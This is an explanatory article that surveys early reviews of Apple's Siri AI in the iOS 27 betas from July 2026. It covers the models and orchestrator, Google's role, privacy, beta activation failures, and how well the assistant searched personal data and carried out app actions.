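# Early reviews of Siri AI in the iOS 27 betas, July 2026

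## What Siri AI is, and who tested it in July 2026

Siri AI is the version of Apple's voice assistant that came with iOS 27, the 2026 edition of the iPhone's operating system. Siri had been on the iPhone since the iPhone 4S in 2011, and through iOS 26 many people used it for little more than timers and the weather. The new version runs on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They can interpret loosely worded requests and compose answers. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on such models.

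Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 at WWDC, its annual developer conference. Developers could install a test version, or beta, the same day. Apple opened a beta to anyone who enrolled on 13 July and released iOS 27 to everyone in September. Several of the best-known early reviews appeared on or around 13 July, after their writers had used the developer betas for about a month.

Apple (2026) promised four main abilities in its press release. Personal context means answering from the user's own messages, mail, photos and other data. Apple's examples are finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Onscreen awareness lets the user ask about whatever the phone is displaying, such as a text about a potluck dinner. World knowledge is Apple's term for answering general questions using the model and the web. App actions are single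 operations inside an app, like creating a reminder. Apple also added a Siri app that keeps past conversations, a Siri mode in the Camera app, and help with writing almost anywhere the user types.

### The promise of 2024 and the delay

Apple showed personal context and onscreen awareness at WWDC in June 2024. Raymond Wong, in Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026), recalls Apple's pitch that users could ask for flight details instead of searching an inbox, or ask about lunch plans with a parent and get the answer from their chat. These features were part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features across its devices. Other parts, including writing tools and notification summaries, came out that autumn, but the new Siri did not.

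Fortune (2025) reported from Apple's June 2025 conference that the company had stopped promoting it. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, told The Wall Street Journal that the quality "didn't converge" as Apple needed, and that Apple had chosen to redesign the system instead of shipping it. According to a summary by the German site Apfelpatient, Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri, later said that Apple had a working but limited Siri and set it aside for a completely new design. Both men were explaining their own company's missed deadline, so their accounts are good evidence of what Apple decided but weaker evidence of how bad the abandoned version was.

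### How a request moves through the system

A user can start a request, such as "Find my hotel confirmation number and put it in a note," by saying "Hey Siri", holding the side button, or swiping down from the Dynamic Island (the black area at the top of the screen) and typing.

The request goes to software that Apple calls the system orchestrator, which routes it to a model on the phone or on a server, depending on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Federighi and his colleagues described the orchestrator to journalists in a briefing after the June keynote.

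To find the hotel's email, the system searches the on-device index, a catalogue of the user's data that the iPhone builds and stores. Apple calls it the Spotlight index, after the iPhone's search feature. Building it can take several days after the upgrade. The index includes data from third-party (non-Apple) apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight. After the search, a language model has to find the confirmation number in the results.

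Writing the note requires an app action. The orchestrator draws on the App Toolbox, Apple's name for the operations available to Siri AI. An operation is available only if the app's developers have declared it through a framework called App Intents. The answer emerges from the Dynamic Island, and the Siri app saves the conversation.

If a user asked about "this hotel" with a booking page open, Siri AI would use the contents of the screen. For current events, the orchestrator uses Apple's World Knowledge Service, which Federighi said the company had been building for several years.

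Five models do the language and image work, according to Apple's technical overview of its third generation of foundation models. Two run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, too many to hold in an ordinary phone's working memory, so Apple keeps the full model in the phone's slower flash storage. For each prompt, a small always-present component selects the groups of parameters likely to be useful, and the phone loads those alongside a shared core, so only 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at a time. The system can change the selection at intervals while it generates an answer.

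The other three models run on servers. AFM 3 Cloud handles general work, ADM 3 Cloud handles images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles complex reasoning and tasks that require operating other software.

A user sees almost none of this. Federico Viticci, the founder of the Apple site MacStories, complained in the site's *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* that the interface doesn't show when a model is reasoning for longer. When Siri AI fails to find an email, a reviewer can't tell from the screen whether the index lacked it, the search missed it or the model misread the result.

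### Google's part

The reviewers disagree about what Google contributes. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, wrote that Siri AI can send the hardest questions to Google's Gemini. Viticci wrote that Siri AI does not use a Gemini model and called it a "Gemini distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. News headlines were also inconsistent. MacRumors published *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) on 8 June, and a day later its report on the briefing had "None" in the headline.

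In a joint statement that Google (2026) published on 12 January, the two companies announced that the next Apple models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In its June press release on Apple Intelligence, Apple (2026) called the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". At the briefing, Federighi said that Apple does not use the models Google deploys to its own customers, the Gemini app's code, or Google Search as the basis for its answers.

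Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, gave more detail about four of the five models, all except Cloud Pro. He said Apple trained them on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and refined them with outputs from Google's most capable Gemini models. Refining a model with another model's outputs is distillation, so Viticci's description is accurate for these four.

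How Cloud Pro was built is less clear. Subramanya said its quality was close to that of the top Gemini models, but his account of the training did not cover it, and "based on" could mean anything from distillation to adapting Gemini itself. Its location is public. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, by Apple's security engineers, says the most demanding tasks run on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), describes the serving platform there as joint work by the two companies.

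Techlicious was right that hard questions can end up in a Google data centre. A model that Apple presents as its own handles them there, under software that Apple controls. This is separate from the Gemini service that Google's customers use.

### What leaves the phone

Wong told Gizmodo's readers that anything involving personal context stays on the device and never goes to the cloud. Apple's press release on Siri AI makes a narrower promise. It describes two components, the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox, as working entirely on the device, but says the models run both on the device and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests too demanding for the phone. Apple says these servers neither store users' personal data nor make it accessible to Apple or anyone else, which suggests that personal data can reach them.

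Apple made the same distinction in a privacy notice for Apple Intelligence that predates Siri AI. It said that models run on the device "when possible", and gave proofreading an email as an example of when the phone may send content out. So the catalogue of a user's mail stays on the phone, but the system may send a message it finds there to a server if the request needs a larger model.

Apple requires those servers to use data only to answer the request and to keep nothing afterwards. Nobody, including Apple's staff, is to have privileged access while the servers run, and an attacker should not be able to single out one user's requests. Apple also publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it, and an iPhone trusts only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. For the machines in Google's cloud, Apple keeps a tamper-evident register of the hardware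 and requires proof from at least two independent vendors of what the most sensitive components are running.

Apple's security engineers wrote in June that the Google-hosted part would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, which none of the July reviewers mentioned. People who tried Siri AI in July were using it before Apple had committed to having every safeguard in place.

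According to the same older Apple documentation, users can partly check this through a report in the Privacy & Security settings that lists the requests a phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute. Wong does not mention consulting the report, and his claim reads more like a summary of Apple's marketing than something he tested.

### Betas, the waiting list and failed activations

The first developer beta came out on 8 June, but testers who installed it still had to join a waiting list for Siri AI, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that day. The first person he knew to get access was Aaron Perris of MacRumors. Public beta 1, released on 13 July, was the same software as the third developer beta. Five more developer betas and a release candidate followed before the finished iOS 27, which Apple dates to 14 September. Apple still labelled Siri AI itself a beta.

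Some testers could never get the assistant to switch on. In *Siri ai not working*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, one tester had cleared the waiting list but still could not use it. The longest account, in *iPhone 16 Pro failing to install new Siri Beta*, comes from a British tester who started with the second beta and saw the message "Adding support for Siri is in progress" through every later version up to the release candidate. The phone used an older Siri throughout. Others in the thread reported the same problem from the first beta onwards, and one had Siri AI working in the first two betas and then lost it.

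In *iOS 27 beta 3/4*, an iPhone 15 Pro owner found hundreds of checks for access to the new Siri in the phone's logs. Each ended in a refusal without any attempt to enrol the device. With a new American account, "Hey Siri" woke the phone, but neither the new assistant nor the old one replied. Apple had marked the tester's two bug reports as having more than ten similar reports.

Several people still had the fault on the September release, and an Apple engineer asked them for patience. The iOS 27.2 developer beta fixed it for some. One user fixed it by re-enabling the App Store, which Screen Time restrictions had blocked. These complaints may not all have the same cause, since at least one poster was trying to get around the restrictions on China. They also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people whose installation went smoothly had no reason to post.

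### Supported phones and regions

iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max, or any model from the iPhone 16 generation onwards. Apple reserves its stronger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, for the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max. The owners of those three phones get more expressive voices and more accurate dictation. Siri AI itself does not depend on the stronger model, as Zac Hall points out in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 public beta is here with Siri AI, iPhone speed upgrades*.

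Siri AI worked only in English at first; Apple added more languages on 26 October. Apple's announcement did not limit it to the United States, and Engadget's reviewer wrote from London, but Wong described it as US-only. The announcement excluded China, where Apple was still working through regulatory requirements, and iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Apple (2026) blamed the European delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. The company said it was looking for a way forward, although Wong wrote that it had announced no plans for Europe. Apple offered Siri AI on Macs in the EU from the start.

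Viticci used Siri AI on a trip from Rome to Gaeta, on the Italian coast, despite the European limit. He does not explain in his column how he had access.

### The reviewers

Four reviews besides Wong's appeared with the public beta or close to it. Viticci published his column the same day. Mat Smith wrote Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*. John Velasco wrote *iOS 27 public beta hands-on preview* (2026) for Tom's Guide, where he had already described his first days with the assistant in *I spent a week with Siri AI*. Techlicious ran a general review of the beta and a separate comparison of Siri AI with old Siri, the version in iOS 26 and earlier.

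The rest are harder to date. Kaycee Hill wrote two guides to useful features for Tom's Guide, *I've been testing Siri AI in iOS 27 for 3 weeks* and *I tried the new Siri AI features*. The first gives the testing period as three weeks in its headline and one week in the line below. Ryan Christoffel wrote *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for* for 9to5Mac after more than a month of use, so it dates from about 8 July or later. Benjamin Mayo's blog post, *The New Siri AI*, has no date. He wrote it during the betas, when Apple had not yet confirmed that Siri AI would launch in September, so it could be from July or the weeks on either side.

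| Author | Outlet | Date (2026) | Phone | Beta version | Length of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mat Smith | Engadget | about 13 July | | developer beta | |
| John Velasco | Tom's Guide | about 13 July | iPhone 17 Pro (pictured) | developer beta 3 | more than a week |
| Kaycee Hill | Tom's Guide, seven features | | | | three weeks or one |
| Kaycee Hill | Tom's Guide, three features | | | | |
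| Raymond Wong | Gizmodo | about 13 July | iPhone Air | developer betas from the first | just over a month |
| Federico Viticci | MacStories | 13 July | | developer betas, including 3 | a month |
| | Techlicious, beta review | about 13 July | iPhone 17 Pro | developer beta 3 | about five weeks |
| | Techlicious, comparison with old Siri | | | | a couple of weeks |
| Ryan Christoffel | 9to5Mac | | | | more than a month |
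| Benjamin Mayo | his blog | | | | |

In the three reviews that identify the phone, Siri AI ran on an iPhone Air or an iPhone 17 Pro. Both have the stronger on-device model, so praise for voices and dictation may not apply to an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 16 or a standard iPhone 17. A reviewer who began in June went through three versions of the software, so a complaint in a July article may describe a fault that Apple had already fixed. Viticci, for example, says that Siri AI worked properly with the Reminders app only in beta 3.

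Each reviewer asked questions about his or her own mail, photos and plans, usually without recording how many attempts worked, and nobody scored several phones on the same list of tasks. A single success or failure shows what Siri AI could do or get wrong in July, but not how often. Reviewers also got different results from the same ability. Wong got useful answers from his notes and messages, while Viticci reported that personal context had never worked for him. A fault that several reviewers found independently, on different phones, deserves more weight than any single anecdote.

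In Apple's own scored comparisons, in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the previous year's server model on 64.7 per cent of text prompts and preferred the older model on 8.7 per cent. Those figures compare the models' answers to prompts, so the reviews are better evidence of how well an assistant searches years of somebody's email. However, the reviews come only from people whose Siri AI had switched on.

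## Finding things in messages, mail and photos

Like a general chatbot, Siri AI should be able to list the airlines that fly to London. With personal context, it should also be able to find the flight the user has booked from the confirmation in their mail. The July reviewers disagreed sharply about how well this worked.

### How the phone finds an answer

Apple overhauled the on-device index for the new Siri, according to MacRumors. In a video for developers, Apple calls it a semantic index, which means Siri AI can match items by meaning as well as by exact keywords. Such systems usually convert each piece of text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks about "time off", Siri can then find an email that mentions only a "holiday".

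Building the index can take a few days, depending on how much data the phone holds, Wong wrote in Gizmodo. Smith wrote in Engadget that it takes several days, and passed on Apple's advice to leave the phone plugged in for longer. In *Siri AI Hands On*, for the technology magazine Wired, Reece Rogers reported that indexing took a little over a week with the first developer beta in June. Anyone who tested Siri AI in the first days after installing iOS 27 may have been searching an incomplete index, and a search that failed then could have succeeded a week later. Smith also noted that users can exclude apps from the search.

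### Searches that worked

The hardest successful search was one Wong ran for Gizmodo. He asked what foods his girlfriend liked, though he had never told Siri AI who she was. It answered from entries in his Notes app and messages she had sent him when they started dating, and added that she doesn't like salad. To do this, Siri AI had to identify her and combine remarks about food from two apps.

Wong's flight to London was easier to find, since a single booking normally contains the whole answer. Siri AI gave him the correct departure and arrival times. He also asked it to find things his father liked and draft an email to his mother suggesting a Father's Day present. It found AirPods 4, which Wong had already considered as a gift.

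*Siri AI Hands On* recounts that when Rogers asked a vaguer question, "What should I do today", Siri AI went through his recent messages and picked out plans that he and his friends had started discussing but never settled. The question didn't mention messages or friends, so Siri AI had to infer that his conversations were relevant.

Smith wrote in Engadget that Siri AI found his passport headshots and pictures of his nieces. When he typed "Black Clover", the name of an anime series, it showed the episode he had most recently watched on the streaming service Crunchyroll. This last result is weaker evidence for personal context than it looks, because Siri AI shares a text box with the iPhone's ordinary Spotlight search in iOS 27, and Spotlight can match a title to an item in the index without a language model.

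Techlicious opened Messages and asked Siri AI for the latest transaction. Siri AI returned a payment from earlier that day, which was not the most recent one. After being corrected, it searched again and found the right payment. Techlicious counted the exchange in Siri AI's favour because it had accepted the correction, but a user who didn't already know the answer would have had no reason to question the first reply.

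### Missing and wrong results

The same reviewer asked when a certain contact had last called. Siri AI replied that it had no record of a call, although the contact had phoned several times over the previous weeks and months. It also found no completed reminders about calling an accountant, though there were several on the phone. Techlicious called the assistant's memory of the user's past "shallow right now".

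In his July column for MacStories, Viticci reported similar trouble in Apple's own apps. When he asked for the notes in a particular folder, Siri AI returned an empty list. It replied that it couldn't get the songs in a playlist, and when he asked for a link from one of his notes, it wrongly answered that the note had no links.

Viticci could at least tell from the playlist reply that the request had failed. In the other answers, Siri AI reported a failed search as a fact about the user's data, saying there were no calls, no notes or no link. Techlicious's reviewer praised Siri AI for admitting when it couldn't find something instead of inventing an answer, but saying that a contact has never called is misleading even if nothing is invented. On this evidence, users in July could not safely rely on Siri AI when it said that something didn't exist.

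Whenever Wong asked for pictures of himself with his sisters, Siri AI announced photos of "Jenny and Angela" and then showed a black space instead. Because it gave two names, the fault may have been in displaying the pictures rather than finding them. On a few other occasions, when he wanted group photos, it mistook his girlfriend for his sister, although Gizmodo reports that it identified her correctly from notes and messages.

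When Rogers asked for photos of a hot pot meal with friends, Siri AI found the right meal but also returned pictures of the group in a hot tub on holiday, according to *I Let Siri AI Show Me Around San Francisco*, another version of his Wired piece. Extra pictures do little harm because the user can see at a glance which ones are wrong, whereas nothing in the results shows when a search has missed an email.

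### The search for last summer's holiday

In his most informative test, Viticci wanted to find out when the MacStories team had taken time off the previous summer. He knew that an issue of the site's newsletter, MacStories Weekly, had mentioned it, and that he had the issue in Apple's Mail app.

Viticci wrote in MacStories that Siri AI found only a general remark about his colleague John recharging after some time off. It missed the right email, so it couldn't give a date. When he gave the same job to ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's assistant for longer tasks, it finished in a minute and listed the weeks the team had taken off.

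The remark about John was on the right subject, so the search had roughly matched Viticci's request and found some relevant text, but it didn't return the email he wanted. That email could have been missing from the index or ranked too low, or the system may have stopped at the first plausible result. An agent like ChatGPT Work can look at a poor result, change the search terms and try again. Viticci wrote that Siri AI is not an agent and that anyone who expects it to handle long research tasks will be disappointed, as he was at first, but finding one email is a much smaller task.

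His comparison proves that the dates could be found, but not that Apple's index was at fault, since he does not say how ChatGPT Work reached the information or whether it searched the same mailbox. He also noticed that Siri AI reliably found recent texts in Messages but struggled with older ones. After these and other failures, he questioned whether the index would cope with years of content from dozens of apps.

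### Gmail and other companies' apps

Smith wrote in Engadget that Siri AI could find his delivery messages only when he used Apple's Mail app, not Gmail, his main email app. Techlicious's reviewer, who also uses the Gmail app, asked Siri AI to pull up some email, but it couldn't. The reviewer concluded that Siri AI can access email only in Apple's Mail app.

Siri AI can't search mail in the Gmail app, but people can make their Gmail messages available to it by adding their account to Apple's Mail app. For anyone else, a large part of what Apple advertised was missing. Apple's own example of finding a hotel confirmation number depends on Siri AI being able to search the user's mail.

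Apple's developer video explains how to connect a third-party app to Spotlight. Developers describe each kind of content in their app, such as a playlist or a message, as an "entity" with a title and other properties. They mark it as indexable and add it to the semantic index. They must then update the index whenever users create, change or delete items, or Siri AI will search an out-of-date index.

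Some apps can't easily index their content in advance because there is too much of it, it is kept on a server or it changes too often. Apple offers these apps a second method, in which Siri AI sends a structured search request and the app returns the matching items. Apple's sample music app uses both methods, indexing playlists but looking up songs on request. A third method passes the user's words to the app's own search screen. A mail service with years of messages on its servers might need both indexing and structured search. Neither Engadget nor Techlicious says whether Google had begun work on either.

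Siri AI may not be able to answer questions about an app's content even when that content is indexed. In *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the developer of a campus app for Ohio State University reported that buildings, accessible entrances and assignments all appeared in Spotlight on iOS 27, but Siri AI used none of them and searched the web when asked about a building. An Apple employee replied that indexing makes items searchable, but that Siri AI can't read an item's details to answer a question such as how many accessible entrances a hall has. The developer would have to build an app action for that exact question.

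This seems to conflict with a summary of another session, in which Apple tells developers that indexing allows both search by meaning and questions about the content. The type of app may explain the difference. Apple says in its video that search by meaning depends on the app's "domain", its word for categories such as maps or clocks, and the developer couldn't find one that neatly fit a directory of wheelchair entrances. Whatever the reason, the thread shows that content can appear in a typed Spotlight search even when Siri AI can't access it, so Smith's Crunchyroll result doesn't settle much.

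### "Never worked" and "solid"

Viticci wrote in July that personal context had "literally never worked" in his examples, while Mayo, in *The New Siri AI*, called the assistant "solid at personal context queries". The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because Viticci seems to have meant something narrower by the term. He had just complained in MacStories that he had yet to see personal context improve any of Siri AI's answers, but a few paragraphs later he said it reliably found recent texts. Apple's description of personal context includes fetching a text on request, but Viticci apparently didn't count that. He was looking for answers like the one Rogers got, where Siri AI used his messages without being told to.

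Mayo gives no examples of his personal context queries, so his verdict is weak evidence by itself. The tech reporter Joanna Stern was also positive after a week of testing in June. 9to5Mac's *Joanna Stern spent one week with new Siri AI* calls a couple of the personal context examples in her video impressive.

The most detailed favourable evidence comes from Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026), published on 17 June after a week with the first developer beta. Its writer repeated three of Apple's keynote demonstrations with personal data and different questions, and judged that Siri AI did as well as it had on stage in nearly all of them. Two of the three required personal data, while the third, about concert tickets, mostly tested general knowledge.

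In the keynote, an Apple engineer asked Siri AI to plan a themed menu that included a recipe his daughter had sent him. Cult of Mac's writer asked about a dessert from a past party. Siri AI correctly named a strawberry jello pretzel salad but dated it to six years ago, although the writer had made it the month before. The last demonstration, on a Mac, began with two brochures for 1980s computers. Siri AI found an email exchange with a reader, more than a year old, about failing components in such machines, and drafted a new message to that reader.

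Siri AI also handled the writer's everyday questions well. It found a confirmation email from November for a book about *Doctor Who*. It also found a group chat in which the writer had promised pancakes and a casserole for breakfast, and then found the casserole recipe. Its worst mistake involved a spreadsheet that listed 49 computers. Siri AI said there were two, and named two that the writer no longer owned.

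Cult of Mac noted that Siri AI cited its sources every time, which made the answers easy to check. A few weeks later, Viticci couldn't always check its answers. When he asked about one trip, the results were out of date and the panel that should have listed the source emails was empty.

The age of the data is one possible explanation for the mixed results. The tests for which reviewers gave some idea of age look like this:

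| Tester | What the tester wanted | Age of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techlicious | latest payment | same day | found on the second try |
| MacStories | texts in Messages | recent | found reliably |
| Techlicious | a contact's last call | weeks to months | not found |
| Cult of Mac | party dessert | about a month | found, with the wrong date |
| Cult of Mac | book preorder | about seven months | found |
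| MacStories | holiday dates | about a year | not found |
| Cult of Mac | email exchange with a reader | more than a year | found |

Siri AI found a year-old email for one tester but failed to find one of about the same age for another. It also failed when Techlicious's reviewer asked about calls, some of them only weeks old. Siri AI may have had no access to the call history at all, which would make the age of the calls irrelevant. Viticci's impression that older messages were harder to find could still be right for his phone, particularly if it holds far more mail than the other reviewers' phones. None of the reviewers says how much data was on the phone.

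Unfinished indexing doesn't explain the results well either. Cult of Mac got its results within about a week, when Rogers's phone would still have been building its index. Viticci had used iOS 27 for a month, and Techlicious's reviewer had spent a couple of weeks on the comparison. Both should have had a complete index by then if theirs took as long as other people's. But an index can stall or fall behind as data changes, and the reviewers couldn't rule that out.

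Cult of Mac had some of the best results with the first beta in June, while Viticci was still reporting failures after beta 3. The software may still have improved between betas, because the two used different data and asked different questions.

Three reviewers found that Siri AI returned the right kind of item but got the date or order wrong. Techlicious's reviewer asked for the latest payment and got an earlier one. Viticci asked for his latest screenshot and got an older one, and his question about a trip brought up stale results. Cult of Mac's dessert result was off by six years. Because the three testers had different data, this problem is less likely to be a quirk of one phone than the blank photos or the confused girlfriend. The missing calls and the empty notes folder probably had other causes.

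### The September release

Viticci was more positive about personal context when iOS 27 came out. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, his long review of the finished system, Viticci (2026) lists it among the advantages that set Siri AI apart, along with its links to iOS and to apps. He describes it as a "built-in knowledge graph about you", meaning a map of the people, places and things in the user's life and how they are connected. He is praising what Apple's position makes possible, and he still called Siri AI's results "hit or miss" overall.

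Viticci's explanation had also changed. In July he had questioned whether the index was a sound foundation, but in September he attributed the uneven results to weaker models and the lack of agent features. He still considered Apple's models well behind those of the leading American AI companies. Siri AI had "eventually clicked" for him, but mainly because it could work with native apps in ways that no outside agent could. It is unclear from these remarks whether the holiday search would have succeeded on the finished version.

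Support for other companies' apps was still arriving in September. The programmer Michael Tsai quotes Apple's announcement from that month in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026), a blog post that collects reactions to the launch. According to Apple, users could already send a WhatsApp message or play an Audible book through Siri, and would "soon" be able to search for a homework assignment in the note-taking app Notability and draft an email in Microsoft Outlook. The quoted passage does not mention Gmail.

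The technology writer David Pogue ran 125 tests on the released version, far more than any July reviewer described. Among other things, he asked for his driver's licence number and for a list of what other people were waiting on him to do. Pogue (2026) sums up the result in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* as "*so* much better than you think" and says he has largely stopped opening apps. His verdict covers everything Siri AI does, not just personal context, but someone who regularly got false answers about his mail would be unlikely to stop opening the mail app.

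## Carrying out tasks in apps and settings

Pogue has largely stopped opening apps, which a person can do only if the assistant can change things as well as find them, such as by moving an appointment or sending a photo. Siri AI does this by choosing from a fixed set of app actions. It can't tap buttons or scroll through an app as a person would, which accounts for many of the failures that reviewers reported in July.

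### Choosing from a fixed list

An app's developer defines each action. For example, the maker of a note-taking app can use App Intents to declare a "create note" action, specify what information it needs, and supply the code that performs it. When a user says "Make a note that the boiler needs a service", a language model has to match the request to this action and fill in the text. The phone then runs the developer's code.

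According to Mayo in *The New Siri AI*, Siri AI can usually find and use the right action if one exists. Otherwise, it replies that it can't help, often with instructions for doing the job by hand. Mayo says this applies to Apple's own apps and the iPhone's settings as much as to third-party apps. Apple still has to build an action for each thing a user might want to do in the Settings app.

Apple's Music app has the same problem. *Siri AI Beta* (2026), a roundup on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes John Voorhees of MacStories, who found that Siri could play a song but couldn't access most of the app's detailed information. AppleScript, Apple's much older automation language for the Mac, can access it. Siri's limited access may be why Viticci couldn't get the songs in a playlist.

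Agents that operate a computer directly don't depend on such a list. Mayo's examples are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which can move the mouse and run commands on a Mac until they finish the job. Such an agent can at least try any button on the screen, even if the app's developer didn't plan for it. Siri AI can take a snapshot of the screen, but it can't press anything.

Declared actions also let Siri AI do more in some iPhone apps than a chatbot with a much stronger model can. Viticci points out in MacStories that Claude can work with Reminders on an iPhone too, but only through EventKit, an older and more limited Apple framework. Siri AI uses the newer App Intents, so it can fetch the tasks in particular sections of a list.

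In practice, the list was shorter than Mayo's account suggests. MacStories' news page *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"* explains that the version Apple released in September understands freely worded requests only in certain areas, such as calendars, reminders and messages. Apple has written templates, called schemas, for the actions in each area. If an app fits none of them, its developer can still offer an App Shortcut, which responds to a set phrase containing the app's name. Siri AI can't use the app's other actions, even if the developer has declared them.

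Apple publishes many examples of what Siri AI can do, but users still have to learn its limits. Mayo calls it competent at actions "as long as you know what actions it can perform". Wong needed about two weeks of trial and error to find out.

### Single actions

In Mayo's best example, he is looking at a place in Apple Maps that he wants to visit, and he tells Siri AI to add it to his calendar for the weekend. Siri AI creates the event without further help and fills in the place's details, which he had always found too laborious to enter himself. He says he now uses Calendar and Reminders more than ever.

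Viticci used Siri AI to create a note in Drafts, a third-party writing app, within seconds. The app's developer, Greg Pierce, had already added early support for the assistant, including a small panel that displayed the new note in the app's own style. Smith, in Engadget, liked controlling timers, stopwatches and alarms without opening the Clock app. Viticci added that one command can often set several timers.

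Wong's attempt to rotate a photo doesn't fit Mayo's rule as well. Apple's list of actions includes "rotate a photo left". Wong reports in Gizmodo that when he asked for this, Siri AI opened the crop tool and told him he could rotate the picture himself. Either the action did not work in the beta or the model picked a different one.

Mayo's rule better explains Wong's other failed request. He asked Siri AI to show how much storage he had left on his iPhone, expecting it to open the right screen in Settings, but it only told him which menus to tap through.

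Smith got even less help when he asked about specific settings. Siri AI gave up at once, without taking him to the right screen, telling him where to find it or explaining why it couldn't help. He doesn't name the settings, and Siri AI may handle some better than others. Still, two reviewers separately had trouble with settings, and Mayo describes the same limit, so this is one of the better-supported complaints from July.

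Siri AI can also choose the right action but fill in the wrong details. In *The Siri AI data sources testing and discovery thread* on the MacRumors forum, one tester of the first beta reported that Siri AI could not consistently tell their main home from a cottage when asked to "go home". It said it would remember the preferred address but did not seem to do so reliably, and the tester had to correct the setting by hand.

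### Reminders through the betas

Viticci tested Reminders more thoroughly than any other app. He uses it as his main task manager and was writing his own software to control it, so he probably asked harder questions than most people would. He had some trouble in the first two developer betas, and Siri's connection to Reminders only began working properly for him in the third.

By then, Siri AI had become able to find tasks by their section in a list. When Viticci asked for the tasks in two sections, it found them but also included one from another section.

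Simpler requests still went wrong. When he asked for the tasks due that day, Siri AI showed him the same ones twice. He had set the Calendar app to display reminders, so Siri AI may have collected each task from both Calendar and Reminders.

When Viticci asked for overdue reminders, Siri AI left some of them out. He objected, and it apologised but cut the list short again. This is a more serious fault than listing duplicates, because a user who trusts an incomplete list could miss something important.

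Viticci thought this resembled how Google's Gemini models handle tool-calling, in which a language model requests data or an action from other software and then uses the result. If he is right, Reminders may have supplied the full list and the model may have dropped items while writing its answer, which Apple couldn't fix by adding more actions.

### Requests with more than one step

Wong was most enthusiastic about chaining tasks. His main example was the Father's Day request, a single command to find a present and draft the email to his mother.

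Siri AI chose a gift that Wong had already considered, which isn't necessarily something his father likes. It then drafted the email but "missed the part about sending the email to my mom". Wong had asked only for a draft, so he presumably means that it left out her address.

Wong found the result impressive even though adding a recipient takes a few seconds. Father's Day in the United States was on 21 June, so he was probably using one of the earliest betas.

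Viticci's request was harder for Siri AI, although it sounds simpler. He asked it to get his latest screenshot from the Photos app and frame it with Apple Frames, a shortcut he made that puts an image of a device around a screenshot. Siri AI picked an older screenshot and then told him that it couldn't perform the two actions in sequence.

Viticci tried again with a different second step, copying the screenshot to the clipboard. Siri AI asked him to confirm the copy, then replied that it couldn't do it. He complains more generally that it "hallucinates abilities it doesn't have".

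Wong's request only required the model to search and then turn the result into an email. Viticci's required the Photos app to pass an image to a separate shortcut. Setting several timers at once is easier than either because no timer depends on another. Only these few examples are available here, but they suggest that in July Siri AI could gather information and act on it once, and struggled when one action needed the output of another.

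Complex requests also seem to need Apple's larger models. Viticci noticed more errors when Siri AI took longer over a request, and he suspected the larger model on Private Cloud Compute, though he called his evidence anecdotal. Apple has since announced daily limits on features that use its powerful server models, starting with iOS 27.3. According to the Apple support document that MacStories quotes, users who reach the limit can still text a friend a dictated address. But asking Siri AI to look up the address of a party, text it to the friend and work out when to leave counts as an advanced request, so they will have to wait for the limit to reset or pay for more.

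### Other companies' apps

Most of Siri AI's deeper abilities work only in Apple's own apps, Velasco writes in Tom's Guide. For example, he would like to order from Dunkin' Donuts through the delivery app DoorDash, but Siri AI can't do that yet.

Velasco's example of a doughnut order shows how much the list of actions leaves out. The customer has to choose a shop, select the items, check the delivery address and pay. An agent that can control the screen could attempt these steps in the ordinary DoorDash app. For Siri AI to do them, DoorDash would have to provide the necessary actions, and Siri AI would have to carry them out in the right order. Ordering food also has little in common with calendars, reminders or messages, which MacStories gives as examples of what the released version supports. Velasco identifies a missing ability but doesn't describe an actual attempt, so his example doesn't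 show how Siri AI responds when someone asks it to place an order.

Some third-party apps worked with Siri AI early on. When Rogers asked for help drafting a text in June, Siri AI asked whether he wanted to send it through Apple's Messages or Meta's Messenger, according to *Siri AI Hands On*. Viticci was puzzled that some apps seemed to work before their developers had updated them for iOS 27 while others didn't. He expected more to work by September if developers added the new features.

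Sparks (2026), in *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, also wanted developers to support Siri AI. He was pleased with it in July, but he could do far more with Claude, which he had connected to several other tools. He thought Siri AI would become much more interesting once his apps could "hand it real work".

Developers could not solve this alone because Apple's schemas left out many kinds of app. In November, Apple announced that it would remove that restriction. Starting with the iOS 27.3 developer beta, developers can mark any of their App Intents as "tools" that Siri AI can use in response to an ordinary request. Each app can have up to 40 tools. Developers can also write "skills", instructions for jobs with several steps. A skill can use up to 32 tool calls, so a job like Velasco's doughnut order should become possible if DoorDash supports it. MacStories expects iOS 27.3 in January 2027,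 but developers won't be able to release apps with tools and skills until the spring.

### Building a shortcut from a description

Smith and Velasco both praised a change to Apple's Shortcuts app, which lets people save a sequence of actions and run it whenever they like. In iOS 27, a user can describe a task in ordinary language and Apple Intelligence assembles the shortcut. Previously, users had to choose and connect the actions by hand, which Velasco found "incredibly overwhelming".

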